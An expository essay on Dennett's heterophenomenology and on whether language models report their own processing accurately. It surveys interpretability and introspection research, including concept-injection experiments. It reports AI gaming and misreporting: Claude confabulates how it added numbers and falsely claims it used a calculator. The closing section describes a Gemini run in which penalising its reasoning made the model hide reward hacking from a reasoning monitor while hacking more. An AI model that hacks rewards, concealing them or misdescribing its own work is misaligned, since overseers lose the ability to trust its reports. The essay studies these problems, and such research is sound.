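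Some of the remaining disagreement is about labels. The psychologist Max Velmans proposes "critical phenomenology", in which researchers accept people's reports as a guide to their experience unless there is a specific reason to doubt them. Dennett challenged him and the philosopher David Chalmers to describe an experiment that this approach would allow and heterophenomenology would forbid. Dennett quotes Chalmers as answering that both approaches can accommodate the same experiments but lead to different interpretations of the results.

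The interpretations differ because the two sides disagree about what there is to report. Velmans, in *Heterophenomenology versus Critical Phenomenology*, argues that one can doubt what people say about their experiences without doubting that the experiences exist. Taylor Carman, in *Dennett on seeming* (2007), accuses Dennett of reducing how things look or feel to the judgments people make about them. Carman accepts that small details of an appearance may be indeterminate, but denies that this makes the appearance just a judgment.

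Suppose someone looks at a lemon in poor light and can't decide whether it looks yellow or grey. Carman holds that the lemon has some look to that person, perhaps a vague one, which the person is struggling to describe. On this view, people can fail to describe correctly even how things seem to them. Dennett holds that the lemon's look to the person consists only of what the person is inclined to judge, which would give people authority over how things seem to them.

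The Shakey example doesn't settle whether people have experiences or only insist that they do. Dennett gives the robot visual processing and a way to talk about it, and these explain its reports without any appeal to experience. This shows how something that has only data could come to insist that it has mental images. A critic can accept every step and still say that people have experience as well as the data and the insistence.

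## Do today's AI systems describe their own processing correctly?

In 1994 Dennett was helping a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology build Cog, a humanoid robot meant to learn about the world, and even learn to talk, through a long artificial infancy. Banks of monitors would show the team what each of Cog's cameras and processors was doing. In *Consciousness in Human and Robot Minds*, Dennett (1994) nonetheless predicted that if Cog learned to converse well, it could "rival its own monitors" as a source of information about its inner workings.

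Dennett thought the monitors' data would be almost as hard to interpret as brain scans. Cog would also keep redesigning itself as it learned, so its makers could no longer claim to understand it just because they had built it. This explains why engineers might need to rely on Cog's reports about itself, but it doesn't explain why those reports would be accurate.

Large language models, which are neural networks trained to predict text, now converse well, and their makers find them hard to interpret. Shakey's designers could choose how much access it had to its own processing. A language model, however, learns to talk about minds from human writing, which includes many explanations of how people did a sum or wrote a poem. It can therefore give an explanation of its own processing that sounds right without any access to it.

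### How a model added 36 and 59

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a real case that closely parallels Shakey's answer about its images. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59, and it answered 95. When they asked how it got that, it described the method taught in schools, which is to add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add 3, 5 and 1 to get 9.

The researchers had also traced the computation by looking for "features", patterns of activity that stand for recognisable properties, and working out which features influenced which others. They found two parallel paths. One estimated the size of the answer, combining a number near 36 with a number near 60 to get a sum near 92. The other worked out only the last digit, using the memorised fact that a 6 plus a 9 ends in 5. Together the two paths gave 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to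 92.

The same 6-plus-9 feature was also active in text that wasn't about sums. In a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it helped the model predict the year, 1995. When the researchers replaced it with a 9-plus-9 feature, the prediction changed to 1998, so the feature helps determine the last digit.

One part of the model's explanation can be read as true, because the model did combine the 6 and the 9 to produce the 5. But nothing in the traced paths corresponds to carrying the 1 or to adding the tens separately.

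The explanation also leads to wrong predictions about mistakes. Someone who forgets to carry the 1 gets 85. If the model works as the tracing suggests, a rough estimate above 100 could also lead it to answer 105, which forgetting to carry can't produce.

The explanation is therefore mostly confabulation as an account of the process, though it is closer to the truth than Shakey's clay story because one of the steps it describes did happen. The model may have been explaining why 95 is correct, which it did well, but the researchers had asked how it got the answer. They think the model learned to add and to explain addition in different ways, and that it learned to explain by imitating explanations in its training text.

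In a purer case of confabulation, the same model wrote that it had used a calculator to find the cosine of 23,423. It had no calculator and couldn't compute the cosine, and the tracing suggested that it had guessed. In another problem, its written steps for finding the square root of 0.64 were accurate, since it did work from the square root of 64. Nobody could have told from the wording alone which account was accurate.

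### Planting a concept

Researchers can change something inside a model and see whether its self-report changes too, without tracing each computation. Lindsey (2025) did this in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* using concept injection, which adds the activation pattern for a known concept to a model's internal state. The model is then asked what it detects.

To get a pattern for "bread", Lindsey recorded the model's activity just before it responded to "Tell me about bread" and subtracted its average activity for other words. He then told the model that researchers could inject "thoughts" into it, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. During this exchange, he added the bread pattern to the model's activity at one layer, a single stage in its processing.

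Claude Opus 4.1, the newest model in the study, reported an injection and named the concept in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the standard Claude models claimed to detect one. Anthropic has since released stronger models, so the 20% figure may be out of date.

A success rate of 20% is low, but the absence of false alarms makes it hard to put down to luck. Lindsey also tested some less interesting explanations:

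- Injection might simply make the model say yes. He injected the same concepts while asking unrelated questions whose answer was no, and the model didn't say yes any more often.
- The model might claim to detect a thought because that gave it an excuse to talk about bread. He changed the prompt so that a model that detected nothing could name any concept it liked. It still detected injections in 18% of 50 trials.
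- The model might notice that it kept writing about bread and work out the rest. He counted only answers that reported an injection before mentioning the concept.

Lindsey requires a self-report to be accurate and "grounded", meaning that it would have changed if the internal state had been different. A model that calls itself a transformer (the standard design for language models) because its makers trained it to say so is accurate but not grounded. Shakey's stored sentence about images failed the same test. The state must also influence the report internally, so a model that infers its state from its own output doesn't qualify. The model must also internally represent that it is in a certain state before it says so; merely producing the word "bread" is not enough. Lindsey grants that his evidence that models meet this last requirement is indirect.

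Even successful reports probably included some invented details. When Lindsey injected a pattern for text in capital letters, Opus 4.1 correctly connected it with loudness or shouting. It added that the pattern stood out unnaturally, a claim the experiment couldn't check.

In another experiment, Lindsey put an out-of-place word such as "bread" into the model's side of the conversation and then asked whether it had meant to say that. The model normally answered that the word was an accident. If he injected the pattern for "bread" earlier in the conversation than the word itself, the model was more likely to answer that it had meant the word, and it made up a reason for it. Injecting the pattern after the word had no similar effect. The model's answer about whether it meant the word therefore depended on its earlier internal state, but its explanation was as unreliable as those of the shoppers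 who had chosen between identical stockings.

### Detecting without identifying

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the main experiment on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, using 821 concepts. At the most sensitive layer, Qwen reported an injection in 53.9% of its coherent answers and Llama in 31.7%. Neither reported one in control trials. But they named the right concept much less often, Qwen in at most 13.9% of answers and Llama in at most 12.9%.

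The models' wrong guesses were largely unrelated to what the researchers had injected. About three-quarters of Qwen's wrong guesses were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong guess. Correct guesses tended to come later in the answer than wrong ones. When Lederman and Mahowald stopped the injection before Qwen began to answer, it detected injections about as often as before, but at many layers it mentioned the right concept much less often.

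They conclude that the models detect that something is unusual but not what it is. If the injection continues, it may eventually make the model say the right word, as it would in any other conversation. If Claude works in the same way, only the first half of Lindsey's successful reports, noticing that something was unusual, came from introspection. Claude would then be like a Shakey whose speech program receives a warning that something is odd about the camera frame, but no information about edges or vertices.

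A model that says yes when asked whether it has received an injection may not have detected one. At many layers, Qwen said yes about as often when Lederman and Mahowald asked whether *another* model had received an injection, so there the injection seems only to have made it more likely to say yes to this kind of question. They therefore concentrated on layers where Qwen rarely said yes about another model. Even at one of those, it said 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and 16.3% of the time it answered yes to a question about Donald Trump injecting thoughts into a cow. It said yes to the question about its own state more often than to any of these.

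*Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) reports signs that a smaller Qwen model, with 32 billion parameters, does retain some information about an injected concept. The researchers injected the concept only while the model processed the opening exchange of a conversation, and removed it before asking about it. The model could therefore detect the concept only from its stored record of that exchange.

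When asked a plain question, the model gave "yes" a probability of 0.3% after an injection and 0.2% without one. When the researchers added a document explaining how a model might access its earlier states, the probability rose to 39.9% after an injection but only to 0.8% without one. The signal was much stronger in the intermediate layers and faded in the last few layers before the output. This fits well with Dennett's comparison with Kissinger and his press secretary, because the information was in the system but mostly failed to reach the part that answered questions. The document did not help every model, however. In a larger Llama model, it cut accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%.

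The researchers also asked the 32-billion-parameter model to pick the injected concept from a list of nine. With the most favourable prompt, its intermediate layers pointed to the right answer 99.9% of the time for "programming" and 89% of the time for "death", but never for "cats" or "bread". Lederman and Mahowald object that injecting a concept can make it a likelier answer even if the model hasn't recognised anything. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues had the model answer with a number from a shuffled list, so the injection couldn't produce a correct answer just by making the model more likely to say the word. But it could still have made one item on the list stand out.

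### Building access in

Researchers can also train a model to report on itself, which makes it more like Shakey, whose designers decided what it could report. Dillon Plunkett and colleagues (2025) trained models to make choices, such as which flat to buy, by giving particular weights to features like natural light and quiet. The researchers had picked the weights at random, so the models couldn't have found them in human writing. The models could report the weights fairly accurately, and further training in reporting on themselves made them more accurate.

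Someone who watched enough of these choices could work out the weights too, so accuracy alone doesn't show that a model has special access to itself. Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025) tested for such access using models' knowledge of language. A language model assigns a probability to any sentence, so researchers can measure which of two sentences it favours and compare this with its answer when asked which is grammatical. If a model has special access, its answers should match its own probabilities better than they match those of a very similar model. They found no evidence of this.

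Their models were fairly small, and the result concerns only knowledge of language. Lederman and Mahowald also cite an experiment by Felix Binder and colleagues in which a model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour.

Geiping (2026), in *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, trained models to report facts about their processing that no outsider could work out from their text. He used models that send each word to a few of many small subnetworks, called experts. In a typical question, the model had to name the expert that layer 17 had ranked highest for the word "cat". One of the models had 256 experts in each layer, so a random guess would almost always be wrong. Training keeps changing a model's internal workings, so answers taken from an earlier run would have taught the model to describe an earlier version of itself. Geiping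 therefore took each correct answer from the same run he was using to train the model.

The models learned to answer many such questions, including some about which next words they had given a high probability. They didn't learn to say what share of the weight the leading expert had received. When two experts were so nearly tied that rounding differences decided between them, a trained model could name one of the two but could only guess which had won.

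Geiping's results come from relatively small open models, but they show that developers can give a language model some access to its own processing. Like Shakey's digit answer, the models' reports can be accurate without being much use to a listener. Knowing which expert handled "cat" doesn't tell the listener what the expert did, just as a list of digit comparisons wouldn't tell most people how Shakey recognised a box.

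### Does reading one's own output count?

How many of these results count as introspection depends on the definition. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) propose a "lightweight" definition, under which a self-report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism that helped cause the report.

Comșa and Shanahan asked Google's Gemini to write a poem about elephants and describe its creative process. It claimed to have read the poem aloud several times, which it couldn't have done. Some of its other claims could be true on a generous interpretation. For example, "thinking about" elephants might refer to activity in the network that represents their features. Comșa and Shanahan still reject the report, because imitation of human writers explains it better than any link to the model's internal states.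 For them, it isn't enough that some interpretation makes the report true, just as it wasn't enough in the case of a Shakey with a stored sentence.

Comșa and Shanahan do accept a different example as a minimal case of introspection. They set Gemini's sampling temperature, which controls how random its choice of words is, to a low value and asked it to estimate whether the temperature was low or high. Gemini judged the answer it was writing to be consistent and unadventurous, and concluded that the temperature was relatively low. They count this as introspection because the setting affected the text and the text affected the estimate. When the temperature was high, Gemini didn't answer the same question accurately.

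In *Missing the Subject*, the philosopher Daria Zakharova argues that this definition is too weak. She says that introspection needs a subject that persists through the process, and that language models don't have one. She also argues that people who introspect can't be wrong about *whose* state they are reporting, whereas Gemini relied on text that would have supported the same conclusion about any other system that wrote it. Her third objection is that a definition based on self-monitoring would include many systems that plainly don't introspect.

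Her point about the text is the strongest objection to the temperature example. Anyone reading Gemini's answer could have made the same estimate, so Gemini was learning about itself by watching its own behaviour rather than from within. Lindsey's requirement that the influence be internal would also rule out this example. Concept injection is harder to dismiss this way, because the model reports the injection before its text shows any sign of it.

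The demand for a persistent subject matters less here, because a system with no lasting self could still describe its processing correctly, whatever the demand implies about self-knowledge. The objection about self-monitoring is more effective against some other definitions that Zakharova groups with Comșa and Shanahan's. Their definition requires an accurate self-report, so a thermostat wouldn't qualify. But a Shakey that reported its own counts of lines and vertices would qualify, and a critic might well think that too generous.

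### Training the report

None of these experiments shows whether a language model has experiences. Cameron Berg and colleagues (2025) found that models often claimed to have experiences when prompts kept directing them to attend to their own processing. The claims became more common when the researchers suppressed features associated with deception and role-play.

A neutral interpreter using Dennett's method can record what the models claimed and what made the claims more or less frequent. This doesn't show that the claims are true. It also doesn't show that the models were lying when they denied having experiences, because suppressing those features could change what a model says for other reasons.

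AI systems' denials that they are conscious aren't good evidence either. Šekrst (*Who Put the I in AI?*, 2026) searched the training material of two families of small open models for statements about being conscious. The standard denial was almost absent from the text the models learned from first, but common in the much smaller set of example dialogues that developers chose later. Šekrst concludes that a trained denial is no better as evidence than a trained claim to be conscious. The models had at most 1.4 billion parameters, and larger ones may differ, but a model that has learned to give a particular answer may give it whatever its internal state.

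Training can also change what a model writes about its processing without improving the processing. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a case at Google in which a penalty for reward hacking was accidentally applied to the reasoning a model writes before its answer. Reward hacking means scoring well without doing the task as intended.

Cheng (2026) quotes results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) in a LessWrong post, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. The results come from a small run that put pressure on the model's reasoning and wasn't part of any product. Terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of hacking in the model's solutions increased by 26%. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4% over the run. In a comparable run without this pressure, mentions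 of hacking stayed roughly constant.

Anyone who judged the model by its reasoning alone would have thought it was hacking less. Written reasoning differs somewhat from Shakey's answers, because it helps produce the result as well as describing how the model reached it. The model also still mentioned nearly two-thirds of its hacks at the end, despite the penalty. But the penalty discouraged mentions of hacking whether or not they were accurate, and Google cites the case as a reason not to penalise what its models write in their reasoning.
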